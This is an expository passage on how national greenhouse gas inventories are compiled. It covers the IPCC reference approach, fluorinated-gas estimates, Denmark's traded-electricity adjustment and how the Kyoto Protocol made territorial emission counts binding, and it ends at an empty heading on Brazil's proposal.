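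Compilers enter production only for primary fuels, such as coal, crude oil and natural gas. For secondary fuels, such as petrol, they enter only imports, exports, deliveries to bunkers and stock changes. If they also entered petrol production, they would count the same carbon twice, once as crude oil and again as petrol. If a country imports 100 petajoules (PJ, a unit of energy) of crude oil, refines it and exports 30 PJ of petrol, its crude oil line is 100 PJ and its petrol line is correctly negative, at −30 PJ. Its total apparent consumption is 70 PJ.

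A hypothetical country mines 200 PJ of coal in a year, imports 50 PJ and exports 80 PJ. Its coal stocks rise by 10 PJ. It sells no coal to international shipping and uses none to make products.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Apparent consumption | 200 + 50 − 80 − 0 − 10 | 160 PJ |
| 2. Common energy unit | 160 × 1,000 | 160,000 TJ |
| 3. Carbon content | 160,000 × 25.8 t C per TJ | 4.13 Mt C |
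| 4. Carbon stored in products | 4.13 − 0 | 4.13 Mt C |
| 5. Carbon actually burned | 4.13 × 0.98 | 4.05 Mt C |
| 6. Conversion to CO2 | 4.05 × 44/12 | 14.8 Mt CO2 |

*TJ = terajoules; t C = tonnes of carbon; Mt C = million tonnes of carbon.*

The second step matters more when the statistics are in tonnes, because a tonne of coal from one mine can contain much more energy than a tonne from another. In that case, compilers multiply the tonnes by the fuel's "net calorific value", the usable heat per tonne. In the third step, they multiply the resulting energy by the fuel's carbon per unit of energy. The workbook's standard values are 25.8 tonnes of carbon per terajoule for most bituminous coal, 20.0 for crude oil and 15.3 for dry natural gas.

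The fourth step removes carbon that stays in products. For coking coal, which steelmakers use, the workbook assumes that 6% of the carbon goes into oils and tars, and compilers then estimate how much of that stays there. The fifth step allows for carbon that remains in ash or soot. The last step converts carbon to CO2. A carbon atom has a mass of 12 units and a CO2 molecule 44, so each tonne of carbon becomes 44/12, or about 3.67, tonnes of CO2.

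With the standard values, the same apparent consumption of 160 PJ would produce 11.6 Mt of CO2 if the fuel were crude oil, or 8.9 Mt if it were natural gas. For coal, 98% of the carbon burns on average, but the share can be as low as 90%, which would reduce the example's result from 14.8 to 13.6 Mt. The IPCC noted in 1996 that fuel qualities and emission factors can differ by up to 10% between countries for nominally similar fuels, and it advised governments to use local values where possible.

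Mistakes in the first step carry through to the emissions estimate. The workbook warns compilers to watch the sign of the stock change. If they entered the 10 PJ increase as a decrease, apparent consumption would be 180 PJ and emissions 16.7 Mt, almost 2 Mt too high.

In theory, the reference approach gives an upper limit on CO2 from the fuel it covers, because it counts carbon emitted as methane or carbon monoxide as CO2. The result can still be too low if the supply statistics or emission factors are inaccurate. The method also misses gas that operators vent or burn off at oil and gas wells, because the production figures leave it out. Compilers estimate those emissions separately.

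The revised workbook, IPCC (1996), keeps the same six steps.

### Checking a count built up from sectors

The reference approach shows how much carbon an economy burned in total, but not how much each sector burned. Governments need the sector figures to design policy, so those with enough data calculate emissions from the fuel that power stations, factories, vehicles and households use, and treat the reference approach as a check. The United Nations recorded in 1995 that countries using their own method for fuel combustion should also apply the IPCC's, report both results and explain any significant difference. Countries without detailed data could use the reference approach as their main method.

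In the coal example, suppose power stations report burning 120 PJ, factories 32 PJ and households 5 PJ. The sectors add up to 157 PJ, which gives 14.6 Mt of CO2 with the same carbon values. The reference approach gave 14.8 Mt, a difference of about 2%. The missing 3 PJ could be coal that small users bought and no survey recorded, a mistake in the stock figures, or coal lost in transport. The compiler has to look for the cause, because the check does not identify it.

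The comparison works best for finding errors in fuel quantities. If the coal contained 5% more carbon than the standard value, both totals would be too low by the same proportion and would still agree. The two sets of statistics are also not fully independent, because the same ministry may have collected both.

Outsiders can repeat the calculation, since international databases hold supply figures for all commercial fuels. The IPCC called the approach "internationally transparent" for this reason. But the IEA and the United Nations get most of their figures from questionnaires that national administrations fill in, so someone who checks a government's inventory against IEA data is often comparing two figures from the same government. Import and export figures can be checked more independently, because the trading partner should have recorded the same shipments.

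The check remained in the guidelines after both early editions. The 2006 edition again offers a reference approach alongside three more detailed levels of method (IPCC, 2006).

### Gases that leak from equipment over years

Fossil fuel usually burns soon after someone buys it, so a year's supply is a good guide to a year's emissions. Supply is not a good guide to emissions of the fluorinated gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators, air conditioners and fire extinguishers. The 1995 edition had reporting tables for HFCs and perfluorocarbons (PFCs) but no methods for estimating them. The IPCC added methods in the industrial processes chapter of its revised manual, IPCC (1996), which also covers sulphur hexafluoride, a gas used to insulate electrical switchgear.

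The chapter distinguishes two measures. "Actual" emissions are the gas that escapes during the year. "Potential" emissions are the gas that could eventually escape from the year's new supply:

potential emissions = production + imports − exports − destruction

This is the Montreal Protocol's formula with destruction as a separate term. The simplest version, Tier 1a, covers only chemicals traded in bulk, as Montreal Protocol reporting did. Tier 1b also covers the gas inside traded products. For example, a compiler multiplies the number of imported refrigerators by the amount of gas in each, and does the same for exports. The IPCC preferred Tier 1b but expected many countries to lack the trade data for it. Tier 2 estimates actual emissions using the types of equipment in use, how fast they leak, and how well technicians recover the gas during servicing and disposal.

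In a hypothetical example, a country with no chemical plant imports 100 tonnes of an HFC. Its factories put all of the gas into refrigerators. They sell refrigerators containing 60 tonnes of it at home and export the rest, containing 40 tonnes, to another country. The refrigerators leak 2% of their gas in the first year.

| Measure | Manufacturing country | Buying country |
|---|---|---|
| Potential emissions, bulk trade only (Tier 1a) | 100 | 0 |
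| Potential emissions, including products (Tier 1b) | 60 | 40 |
| Actual emissions in the first year (Tier 2) | 1.2 | 0.8 |

*Tonnes of HFC.*

The country that made the chemical has potential emissions of zero because it exported everything. Compilers still separately estimate its leaks during production and distribution, for which the manual's standard value is 0.5% of output, or half a tonne here.

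Only the third row counts emissions by territory. The first two rows measure additions to a stock of gas and greatly overstate the first year's emissions. In both countries, potential emissions under Tier 1b are 50 times the actual figure. The overestimate persists as long as sales keep growing, because each year's new supply exceeds what escapes from older equipment. The IPCC thought the market might take 15 to 20 years to settle in industrialised countries and ten years longer in developing ones.

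It recommended estimating actual emissions wherever countries had the information. Estimating potential emissions was the basic method any country should be able to apply. As with CFCs, data on production and trade were easier to obtain than estimates of leaks. Countries could start with some breakdown of use by type of equipment. In the manual's examples, refrigeration and air conditioning accounted for 99% of HFC and PFC use in Norway and 76% in the United Kingdom in 1994.

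The IPCC reasoned that potential and actual emissions become equal over about 50 years, because all the gas escapes unless someone destroys it. This removes the error in timing, but emissions can still be assigned to the wrong country. If nobody destroys any gas in the example, 60 tonnes eventually escape in the manufacturing country and 40 in the buying country. Tier 1b assigns these amounts correctly from the start, but Tier 1a permanently assigns all 100 tonnes to the manufacturing country. A count of traded stock therefore needs data on products containing the gas, as well as on bulk shipments, to show where the gas escapes.

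## 1996: the dispute over traded electricity

Under the IPCC's 1995 guidelines, a power station's emissions belong to the country where it stands, whoever uses the electricity. Denmark departed from this in its first report under the Convention. It had imported a lot of electricity in 1990, so it added the CO2 its own power stations would have emitted generating it. According to UNFCCC's *Methodological issues* (1996), this changed Denmark's CO2 emissions for the year by about 12%.

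The adjustment mattered because industrialised countries measured their progress against 1990, and a higher starting figure makes it easier to show a reduction later. In June 1996 the Convention's secretariat set out how countries could treat traded electricity, in that paper and in a more detailed companion, UNFCCC (1996). The two papers give reasons for and against counting emissions at the source, which neither the Convention nor the 1995 guidelines had done.

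### Why traded electricity is a hard case

When a coal plant supplies a household across the border, the CO2 is emitted in one country and the benefit goes to another. The same is true of exported steel, but a buyer of steel can usually find out which mill made it. Electricity from many power stations mixes on the grid, so the importing country cannot tell from its own records which of them supplied it.

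Countries were trading substantial amounts of electricity. In 1993, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden exchanged 18 terawatt hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt hours), equal to 5% of what they generated. Western European countries exchanged 137 TWh, or 7%. Soviet planners had sited power plants without regard to the borders between republics, so some of the new states depended on plants in other countries. The secretariat expected trade to increase as governments opened their electricity markets and companies laid new cables.

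The direction of trade could also change with the weather. Norway got more than 99% of its electricity from hydropower, while Denmark's system was about 97% thermal and relied heavily on coal. Norway and Sweden sold surplus electricity in wet years and bought it from their neighbours in dry or cold years, so Denmark's emissions depended partly on rainfall in Norway.

Trade statistics show where electricity crosses a border, which is not necessarily where people use it. In 1993 Denmark imported 6.1 TWh from Norway and Sweden and exported 3.6 TWh outside the Nordic group, in practice to Germany. These figures don't show whether Germany received Danish coal power or Norwegian hydropower that had passed through Denmark.

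Other governments had dealt with the problem differently in their first reports. The Netherlands included net electricity imports in its projection for 2000 but counted no emissions from them, and Switzerland left the emissions from traded electricity out of its projections. The secretariat warned that such differences made inventories hard to compare. Two countries could also count the same emissions, or both could leave them out.

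### The generator option and the bilateral agreement option

Either the exporting or the importing country could account for the emissions. Only the exporter knows which power stations were running, so the secretariat quickly ruled out leaving the calculation to the importer alone, which left two options.

Under the "generator option", which is the territorial count, each country reports all the emissions from its power stations, including those from electricity sold abroad. One advantage the secretariat listed was that all Annex I Parties already collected data on the fuel their power stations burned, and the IPCC guidelines provided a method for calculating emissions from these data. The other was that governments did not have to discuss the quantity and nature of their trade with one another.

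The disadvantage is that emissions from generating traded electricity count in the exporter's inventory rather than in that of the country using it. A country that exports electricity from fossil fuels may therefore find it harder to meet its target. An importer can meet its own target partly by closing a power station and importing electricity instead.

Under the "bilateral agreement option", the importer adds emissions to its inventory and the exporter subtracts them, using information shared by the two governments. The secretariat also saw two advantages in this option. The country that uses the electricity takes the main responsibility for its emissions, and countries that want to reduce emissions jointly through electricity trade can do so openly. The secretariat cited a study of Denmark, Norway and Sweden which found that accepting one common goal and trading electricity could both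 significantly lower the cost of reducing emissions. This finding is weaker support for bilateral accounting than it may seem, because countries with one common goal can tell whether they have met it without dividing the emissions among themselves.

The bilateral option's drawbacks were practical. Governments would have to exchange data, compare calculations and agree on the adjustments, and nobody had a method for estimating emissions in another country. The secretariat asked, among other things, whether to calculate emissions for every trade or once a year, how to divide transmission losses, and what to do when more than two countries were involved.

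The hardest choice was whether to calculate the emissions from traded electricity using the exporter's average generation mix or the plants that actually supplied the exports. Suppose a country generates 80 TWh from nuclear power and 20 TWh from coal, which emits 0.9 Mt of CO2 per TWh. Its emissions are 18 Mt. It exports 10 TWh to a neighbour that has no power stations. On average, the country emits 0.18 Mt per TWh, so it would transfer 1.8 Mt to the importer. But if its nuclear plants run all the time and it burns extra coal to supply its neighbour, the exports cause 9 Mt of emissions.

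The secretariat pointed out that the choice does not affect the two countries' combined total, which is 18 Mt in the example, as long as both use the same figure. If the exporter subtracted 9 Mt but the importer added only 1.8 Mt, 7.2 Mt would be missing from both inventories.

A common method could have removed most of these drawbacks, and the secretariat suggested that the Conference of the Parties might adopt one. The generator option's main drawback would have remained, because a rule that counts emissions at the power station does not make the importer responsible for them, however good the data are. But the bilateral option also depends on the territorial count, because an exporter has to know what its own power stations emitted before it can transfer any emissions.

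### Eight questions for judging an allocation

The same June paper contains a list of questions for judging how to assign emissions to countries. The secretariat wrote them for fuel used by international ships and aircraft, and it did not apply them to electricity. In slightly shortened form, UNFCCC asks:

1. Could a Party feasibly control the emissions assigned to it?
2. Could the Parties produce the necessary data with sufficient precision?
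3. Does the method follow the "polluter pays" principle?
4. Is it equitable?
5. Does it cover all international emissions?
6. Does it suit all greenhouse gases?
7. Should it apply to both aircraft and ships?
8. Does it provide a suitable basis for projections?

Control and measurability come first, though the secretariat did not say that the order reflected their importance. None of the questions mentions sovereignty.

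The secretariat also looked at how countries already counted other emissions. They assigned road emissions to the place where drivers bought fuel and cement emissions to the place where they occurred. They did not assign emissions according to individual people or goods in any sector. This comparison favoured methods that governments were already using, but it only described current practice, so a country that thought the practice unfair had no reason to be persuaded by it.

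A strictly territorial count worked badly for ships and aircraft. The secretariat listed eight possible ways of assigning their emissions, including one that gave each country everything emitted in its "national space". It considered this one of the less practical options because emissions over the high seas would not be assigned to any country. The territorial count works for power stations partly because every power station is in some country.

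For electricity, the first question fairly clearly favours counting emissions in the generating country, whose government can regulate what its power stations burn. Danish law even allowed the energy minister to order electricity companies to use specific fuels, as the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Description of energy-related Acts and measures* explains. An importing government has no such power over a foreign plant, although it can reduce demand at home or buy from a cleaner supplier. The question about data also favours the generating country, for the reasons the secretariat had given.

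The other questions give less support to counting by territory. The polluter in "polluter pays" could be the company that burns the coal or the customer who wants the electricity. On equity, an exporter can reasonably object that generating electricity for a neighbour uses up its own target, but the importer can reply that the exporter earns money from the sale. For projections, a generating country has to forecast its exports under either option, and these may depend on rainfall elsewhere.

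### How Denmark adjusted its 1990 figure

The inventory table in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Denmark 1990* shows ordinary and corrected totals in gigagrams (Gg), or thousands of tonnes.

| Item | CO2 in 1990 (Gg) |
|---|---|
| National total | 52,277 |
| Correction for electricity exchange | + 6,253 |
| Correction for climate variation | + 1,703 |
| Corrected national total | 60,233 |

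The electricity correction was 12% of the national total, and the electricity and weather corrections together were 15%. Both raised the 1990 figure because Denmark had bought an unusually large amount of electricity from abroad that year and the weather had been milder than usual.

*Denmark's Second National Communication on Climate Change*, published by the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, describes the methods. For electricity, statisticians assumed that Danish power stations would have generated the imported electricity from their average mix of fuels, and they took into account the heat that the same plants supplied to district heating networks. In years when Denmark was a net exporter, the correction reduced the total.

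To adjust for the weather, the statisticians used degree days, which measure how cold it was and for how long. Denmark had 2,093 degree days in 1990, compared with 2,691 in a normal year. The statisticians assumed that half of the demand for heat depended on the outdoor temperature and that the other half, which included heating tap water, did not. On that assumption, heat demand in 1990 was about 89% of normal, so they multiplied it by roughly 1.125 to estimate demand in a normal year.

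The electricity correction was meant to remove the effect of rainfall in Norway and Sweden. A simplified example shows how it differs from the secretariat's two options. A country uses 30 TWh of electricity every year, and its own power plants burn coal, emitting 0.9 Mt of CO2 per TWh. In a wet year it generates 24 TWh and imports 6 TWh of hydropower from its neighbour. In a dry year it generates 36 TWh and exports 6 TWh.

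| Method | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Generator option | 21.6 | 32.4 |
| Bilateral option, actual sources | 21.6 | 27.0 |
| Danish-style correction | 27.0 | 27.0 |

*The coal-burning country's emissions in Mt CO2.*

The Danish method gives the same result in both years, which helps a government judge whether its policies are working. Under the generator option, emissions would seem to rise by half between the wet year and the dry one, even though the country used no more electricity.

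But in the wet year the correction adds 5.4 Mt that nobody emitted. The imports came from hydropower, so a bilateral agreement based on actual sources would add nothing, and a consumption-based count almost nothing. When Denmark raised its 1990 figure, it was therefore estimating what it would have emitted in a year with normal rainfall, not taking responsibility for its neighbours' emissions. If every country did this without coordinating, the sum of the inventories could differ from what the world had emitted.

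The agency had doubts about the method too, because it assumed that all the variation in electricity trade came from rainfall. The agency noted that trade in recent years might also reflect a more systematic change. If Danish companies had started to export coal power regularly because it was profitable, the correction would remove real and lasting emissions from Denmark's adjusted total. The agency was working on a new method that would have no systematic bias over several years.

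The secretariat discussed similar arguments about adjusting inventories for temperature. One Party had said that without adjustments it was unclear how much of a change in emissions came from policy and how much from the weather. Another replied that the Convention set an explicit base year and that negotiating adjustments was not worth the complexity. The secretariat noted that adjusting the base year could change how much effort a country needed to meet its commitment, and that adjusted inventories "would not reflect real emissions".

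### Both figures, and no final decision

Within weeks, on 17 July 1996, two of the Convention's permanent committees recommended new reporting guidelines to the Conference of the Parties. Under the UNFCCC's *Guidelines for the preparation of national communications by Annex I Parties* (1996), a country that adjusts its inventory for factors such as weather or electricity trade should explain its method and provide "both adjusted and unadjusted data". The same applies if it adjusts the base year in its projections. This rule does not specify which figures count towards a commitment.

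The Conference then asked one of the two committees, the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), to take up the June papers in December. SBSTA invited governments to submit their views, and the secretariat issued the submissions under the same title as its first June paper. The catalogue record of this collection, UNFCCC's *Methodological issues* (1996), lists responses from Australia, Bulgaria, Denmark, Ireland, Mexico and Switzerland. The International Civil Aviation Organization also sent comments.

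Pakistan's comments arrived too late for the collection and appeared in UNFCCC's addendum to *Methodological issues* (1996). Pakistan wrote that it did not trade electricity but might later do so with neighbours such as Tajikistan. It wanted inventories to contain only data without temperature adjustments, with any adjustment given in a remark. It also raised a problem almost identical to Denmark's. If 1990 had been wetter than average, a country with hydropower would have burned less fuel than usual, and Pakistan suggested treating this in a similar way.

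SBSTA debated the matter in Geneva on 17 December, according to the *Report of the Meetings of the Subsidiary Bodies* by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that reports on UN environmental talks. Denmark said that climatic factors caused random fluctuations in its emissions from electricity, and it wanted to go on reporting both actual and adjusted levels. The United States objected to the inconsistencies caused by ad hoc adjustments. It called for countries to account for emissions where the electricity was generated, with trade data as a supplement. Australia and New Zealand also preferred unadjusted figures.

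Australia added that traded electricity was part of a more general issue, trade in goods whose production emits a lot of carbon. This point could support either side. If importers should answer for the emissions from producing their electricity, then arguably they should also answer for those from producing their steel and aluminium. A government that thought this unworkable for metals therefore had a reason to reject it for electricity.

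Most speakers preferred unadjusted inventories with adjusted figures as a supplement, but on 18 December SBSTA put off a decision on revising the guidelines and asked for more work on electricity, on fuel for ships and aircraft, and on adjustments in general. The generator option remained the normal method because it was already in the IPCC guidelines, although governments had not formally chosen it over the bilateral option.

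### What the adjustment meant for Denmark's target

The choice of figure became more important once Denmark had a binding target. Under the EU's division of its Kyoto Protocol obligation, Denmark had to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 21% below the base-year level in 2008–2012. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Denmark's Third National Communication on Climate Change* calculated the target in two ways.

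| | Unadjusted base year | Base year adjusted for electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Base-year emissions | 69.5 | 75.8 |
| Annual target, 21% lower | 54.9 | 59.9 |
| Change by 1996 | +30.6% | +19.7% |
| Change by 2001 | −0.3% | −8.5% |

*Emissions in Mt CO2e. The figures cover all the greenhouse gases in the Protocol, so they are higher than those for CO2 alone.*

The agency called the lower target "legally binding" and described the higher one as the burden agreed within the EU. The targets differed by 5 Mt a year, or 25 Mt over the five years. The higher base-year figure includes only the electricity correction. Denmark had dropped the correction for mild weather from this comparison.

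The percentages for 1996 show why Denmark wanted an adjustment. That year was dry in the Nordic countries, and Danish power stations generated more electricity to make up for the missing hydropower. Denmark's emissions reached 90.8 Mt, then fell by almost 10 Mt the following year. The target covered five years, so wet and dry years could partly cancel out, but the base year was a single wet year.

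However, the second column compares an adjusted base year with later years that the agency did not adjust. If Denmark had again emitted 69.5 Mt and imported as much electricity as in 1990, its emissions would have appeared 8% lower even though nothing had changed. A consistent comparison would adjust both the base year and the later years, as Denmark's own inventory method did.

Denmark's final emissions allowance included no adjustment for the electricity it had imported in 1990. UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Denmark* (2007) puts Denmark's base-year emissions at 69.3 Mt, close to the unadjusted 69.5 Mt, and applies the 21% reduction that Denmark had accepted under a 2002 EU decision. Over five years this gives 69.3 × 0.79 × 5, or about 274 Mt. Greenland, which is outside the EU and had to reduce its emissions by only 8%, added another 3 Mt, bringing the Kingdom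 of Denmark's total allowance to 276,838,955 tonnes. Other EU members could still compensate Denmark in another way, but this would not change the emissions in its inventory.

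## 1995 to 2005: the Kyoto Protocol makes the count binding

When governments argued about Denmark's electricity in 1996, no country had a binding limit on its emissions. The Convention gave Annex I Parties only the aim of returning to 1990 levels by 2000. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, turned that aim into legally binding limits and used national inventories to measure compliance.

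### From Berlin to the final night in Kyoto

The Kyoto talks began with the Berlin Mandate, a decision of the first Conference of the Parties in spring 1995. The Parties described the existing commitments as "not adequate" and asked for numerical limits for Annex I Parties, with no new commitments for developing countries. A negotiating group chaired by Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, an Argentine diplomat, met eight times before Kyoto. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000) follows each article from the first proposals to the final wording. Depledge witnessed the talks and wrote the history under contract to the Convention's secretariat, and Estrada reviewed it.

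Governments disagreed about almost every part of the targets. Small island states wanted a 20% cut in CO2 by 2005, while the United States offered to return emissions of all greenhouse gases to 1990 levels in 2008–2012. Some governments wanted one percentage for everyone, while others wanted to vary it by criteria such as population growth, income per head or the share of renewable energy but could not agree on a formula.

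On 9 December Estrada circulated his own list of targets because no government had sent him a new official figure by his deadline. He based it on earlier pledges and what he had learned about each delegation's position. At the last meeting, representatives brought their final numbers to the podium, and the secretariat entered them in a blank annex. All but nine Parties kept Estrada's figure. The European Union accepted a cut of 8%, Iceland was allowed a rise of 10%, and the combined target was 5.2% below the base year.

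Each government had therefore accepted a target set as a percentage of its own inventory total, based on what it thought it could manage. A different counting method would have changed the total it used to make that judgment.

### No recorded debate over whose emissions to count

In the negotiations over targets, inventory methods, reporting and review, Depledge records no proposal to count emissions by consumption or ownership. She also records no discussion in which governments chose the territorial count over an alternative. They carried it over from the reporting rules they already had.

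Article 3.1 of the Protocol obliges Annex I Parties to ensure that "their aggregate anthropogenic carbon dioxide equivalent emissions" stay within their limits, according to the text on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government website. The article does not mention territory or explain which emissions count as a Party's own. The Protocol defines terms such as "Party" and "Montreal Protocol" and otherwise relies on the Convention's definitions, which tie emissions to an area without identifying it.

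The Kyoto Protocol's territorial boundary came from the methods for estimating emissions. When governments adopted the Protocol, they also adopted a decision instructing Parties to use the IPCC's revised 1996 guidelines, which contain the territorial rule. The list of sectors in Annex A also comes from those guidelines, because delegates asked for all the sectors in them.

Negotiators argued about coverage, mostly about which gases and sources they could measure well enough. The United States raised the possibility of leaving out sources that scientists knew too little about, and New Zealand wanted to group sources by the quality of their data. At one point Estrada put square brackets around the most uncertain categories to show that they were still in dispute. In the end, Annex A covered six gases and every sector except land use and forestry, which got separate rules.

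Two exceptions to the territorial count also entered the binding system. Emissions from fuel for international ships and aircraft stayed outside national totals (UNFCCC 2005). The secretariat had calculated how including them would change the strength of the proposed targets, so delegates knew that this choice affected the numbers. The second exception was for emissions from "multilateral operations", meaning missions under the UN Charter. These are also reported separately, although a strict territorial count would assign them to the country where the mission takes place. The United States first raised the matter at the end of the last full negotiating session before Kyoto.

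Trade came up in the talks mainly when countries negotiated targets. Australia proposed easier targets for countries whose exports caused high emissions or contained a lot of fossil fuel. This came closest to the idea behind a consumption-based count, since it treated production for foreign customers as a reason for leniency. But the proposal would still have counted the emissions in the exporter's inventory, not the importer's. Estrada dropped Australia's criteria along with all the others when he turned to individual pledges, although Australia still got a target that let its emissions grow.

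Several oil-exporting countries, concerned about lost income, also wanted Annex I Parties to report every year how their climate policies affected imports of fossil fuels and other goods. Their proposal would not have changed which emissions each country counted.

Depledge was writing a history of the treaty text, so she could have left out a remark that no government turned into a proposal. The idea was available, since Australia had already linked electricity to other traded goods in December 1996 and academics had begun to warn about emissions in trade. But a formal proposal to redraw the boundary would have affected Article 3 or Article 5, and she covers both in detail, so she would probably have mentioned it. Governments most likely kept the territorial count because it was in use and nobody contested it. Estrada resisted a 1995 base year for a similar reason, fearing it would open a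 new debate on one of the few points where governments agreed.

### From a percentage to a number of tonnes

The Protocol calls a country's limit its "assigned amount". For the first period, 2008 to 2012, Article 3.7 sets out the calculation:

assigned amount = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5

The target percentage is the share of base-year emissions that a country may still emit, so a cut of 8% appears in Annex B as 92. Multiplying by five turns the annual level into a total for the whole period. The United States had promoted limits covering several years, partly to smooth out yearly swings in emissions caused by weather and the economy.

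Most countries used 1990 as their base year. Some former Eastern Bloc countries could choose an earlier year, from before their economies collapsed. Poland used 1988 and Hungary used 1985 to 1987, according to the Centre for Science and Environment's *Briefing Kyoto*. Any Party could also choose 1995 for the three groups of fluorinated gases. Japan had wanted a later base year because emissions of these gases had grown since 1990 in many countries. Norway had already cut its own, so it objected to making 1995 compulsory, which would have lowered its limit.

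A country that emitted 100 Mt CO2e in 1990 and accepted a cut of 8% had an assigned amount of 100 × 0.92 × 5, or 460 Mt, for the five-year commitment period. It could emit more than 92 Mt in one year if it emitted less in another.

This example shows what would have happened if governments had changed the boundary after agreeing on the percentages. Two countries each emit 100 Mt within their territory in 1990, and each must cut by 8%. In 1990, producing the first country's net imports from the second causes 15 Mt of emissions in the second. By 2008–2012, these emissions have doubled to 30 Mt a year.

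| | Importer, territorial | Importer, consumption | Exporter, territorial | Exporter, consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-year emissions | 100 | 115 | 100 | 85 |
| Assigned amount | 460 | 529 | 460 | 391 |
| Emissions, 2008–2012 | 450 | 600 | 480 | 330 |
| Result | 10 below | 71 above | 20 above | 61 below |

*Mt CO2e. The first row is for one year and the others are for five.*

When emissions are counted by territory, the importer complies and the exporter does not, but counting by consumption brings the exporter into compliance and puts the importer 71 Mt over its limit. Together, the two countries are 10 Mt over their combined limit under either count, so the change affects which government is in breach of the treaty but not total emissions.

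Even the combined limit would change if the two countries' percentages differed. If the exporter had Iceland's target of 110% instead, moving 15 Mt of base-year emissions to the importer, at 92%, would cut the combined assigned amount by 15 × 0.18 × 5, or 13.5 Mt. Every pledge would therefore have been open to renegotiation, including those of countries with balanced trade, because other countries' efforts would no longer match what they had accepted in Kyoto.

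Negotiators understood this problem from smaller changes. Several refused to settle three gases in Kyoto and leave three others for the following year, because they would not have known the full extent of their commitment when they signed. Estrada pressed the group on forests to finish quickly for the same reason. Under Article 5, changes to the inventory methods or to the global warming potentials apply only to commitment periods that governments adopt after the change, although a government can still improve its data for an existing target.

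At the final meeting, Australia proposed a sentence that added emissions from land-use change to some countries' 1990 base-year figures. Estrada read it out, and the meeting adopted it without objection. For a country with a target of 100% of base-year emissions, adding 20 Mt from forest clearance to the base year would raise the assigned amount by 100 Mt over five years. If the country had largely stopped clearing forests by 2008, it could use most of the increase to cover emissions from fuel.

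In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol set emission limits as percentages of base-year emissions, not in tonnes. The European Commission's (2001) proposal for ratifying the Protocol left the member states' limits in tonnes open until their base-year figures were definitive, which could take until the end of 2007.

The date the Protocol took effect also depended on the inventories. At least 55 Parties had to ratify it, including Annex I Parties that together produced at least 55% of Annex I CO2 emissions in 1990. An earlier draft had used a threshold based on world emissions, but the secretariat pointed out that most developing countries had not officially reported any figures. A threshold of 75%, which Japan and Canada wanted, would have let the United States block the treaty by itself. The Protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005 (United Nations, *Protocole de Kyoto*, 1997).

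### National systems, reviews and corrections

Binding limits required better inventories than governments were producing. In 1998 the secretariat examined the inventories of 34 Annex I Parties, all of which said they had followed the IPCC guidelines. UNFCCC (1998) reports that no two Parties used identical methods, and that all but two of those that had filed a second national report had recalculated their base-year emissions.

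The revisions could be large. When Sweden improved its method for road transport, its estimate for the transport sector fell by 24% and its estimate of total base-year emissions fell by 10.5% as a result. For the country with an assigned amount of 460 Mt, a correction of that size would remove about 48 Mt. If the country recalculated every year consistently, its emissions in later years would also look lower, so its target would not necessarily be harder to meet.

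Identical methods would have made the inventories easier to compare and check. The secretariat warned that identical methods would also fail to account for differences in countries' capacity and hold back improvements in accuracy. The Protocol's designers kept the flexible guidelines and added four kinds of control.

The first was a "national system", a country's arrangements for estimating its emissions. Article 5.1 required Annex I Parties to have one at least a year before the commitment period began. Governments agreed on guidelines for these systems in Marrakesh in November 2001 and encouraged Annex I Parties to apply them as soon as possible, according to UNFCCC (2001).

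Parties continued to file annual inventories under the Convention and, under Article 7 of the Protocol, added the information needed to show compliance. Most governments wanted to extend the existing reports rather than create a separate system.

Third, Article 8 required expert teams convened by the secretariat to review the reports and make a "thorough and comprehensive technical assessment" of how each Party was carrying out the Protocol. Negotiators limited the secretariat's own role by changing an earlier draft, which allowed it to "identify" questions about a Party's performance, so that it could only "list" them. Other Parties could raise questions too.

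The last control, an idea from the United States, was the power to correct a government's figures. Under Article 5.2, an "adjustment" replaces a government's estimate if the government has not used the agreed methods. If a country left out methane from its landfills, for example, and a review team estimated it at 2 Mt CO2e, the adjustment would add 2 Mt to that year's total. This stops a government from meeting its target by leaving out a source.

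A draft decision in UNFCCC (2005) made a country's right to use the Protocol's trading mechanisms depend on following the inventory and reporting rules, and put the compliance committee's enforcement branch in charge of this condition. A government could therefore lose access to emissions trading because its inventory broke the rules, even if its emissions were low.

All four controls depend on the information a government can collect within its own country. A review team can question a figure and recalculate it, but it cannot order a power company to hand over its fuel records, as the company's own government can. Even with this power, a government may get conflicting figures. The secretariat found that different organisations in Finland disagreed by 6–7% on how much hard coal, peat and black liquor (a fuel from paper-making) the country used, but a Finnish ministry has the authority to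 resolve such a dispute.

A consumption-based limit would have been much harder to review. To check an importer's figure, the experts would have needed data from the factories that made its imports, many of them in countries with no target and no duty to file yearly inventories. If they found an error in one exporter's data, they would have had to correct the totals of every country that bought from it. This is a strong argument for the territorial count in a treaty with penalties, but a weaker one for a published statistic, where a rough estimate can still be useful.

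*Trendsetter for territorial schemes*, a 2015 book chapter, describes UNFCCC national inventories as the longest-running system for monitoring, reporting and verifying greenhouse gas emissions.

### What a government can be held to

The control reason appears in the word "ensure" in Article 3.1 of the Protocol. To ensure a result, a government needs the power to bring it about, and most of that power applies only within its own territory.

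Other parts of the Protocol support this reading. The EU wanted Parties to coordinate certain climate policies, but the final text largely lets each government choose its own, in accordance with its "national circumstances". Governments could accept binding emissions targets more easily when they could decide how to meet them.

However, governments never fully controlled the emissions from their territory. The Protocol's targets covered a five-year period partly because weather and economic swings, which governments cannot prevent, also affect emissions. In several former Eastern Bloc countries, emissions fell because the economy collapsed. Russia and Ukraine still obtained targets that required no reduction from 1990 levels, so a country could meet its target without any climate policy.

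When governments or companies reduced emissions abroad, Kyoto adjusted the limits of the countries involved. Under "joint implementation", an investor from one Annex I country could pay for a project that reduced emissions in another. If the project saved 1 Mt and the investor's country received credit for all of it, 1 Mt moved from the host country's assigned amount to the investor's country's. The host's inventory still counted the emissions released within its territory.

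The clean development mechanism does something similar for projects in developing countries. These countries have no assigned amount to subtract from, so the credits only increase what the buyer may emit. The EU's agreement to meet its target jointly also changed countries' emission limits but not their inventories. An early version allowed Portugal to increase its emissions by 40% while Luxembourg cut its own by 30%.

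### Brazil's proposal on historical responsibility

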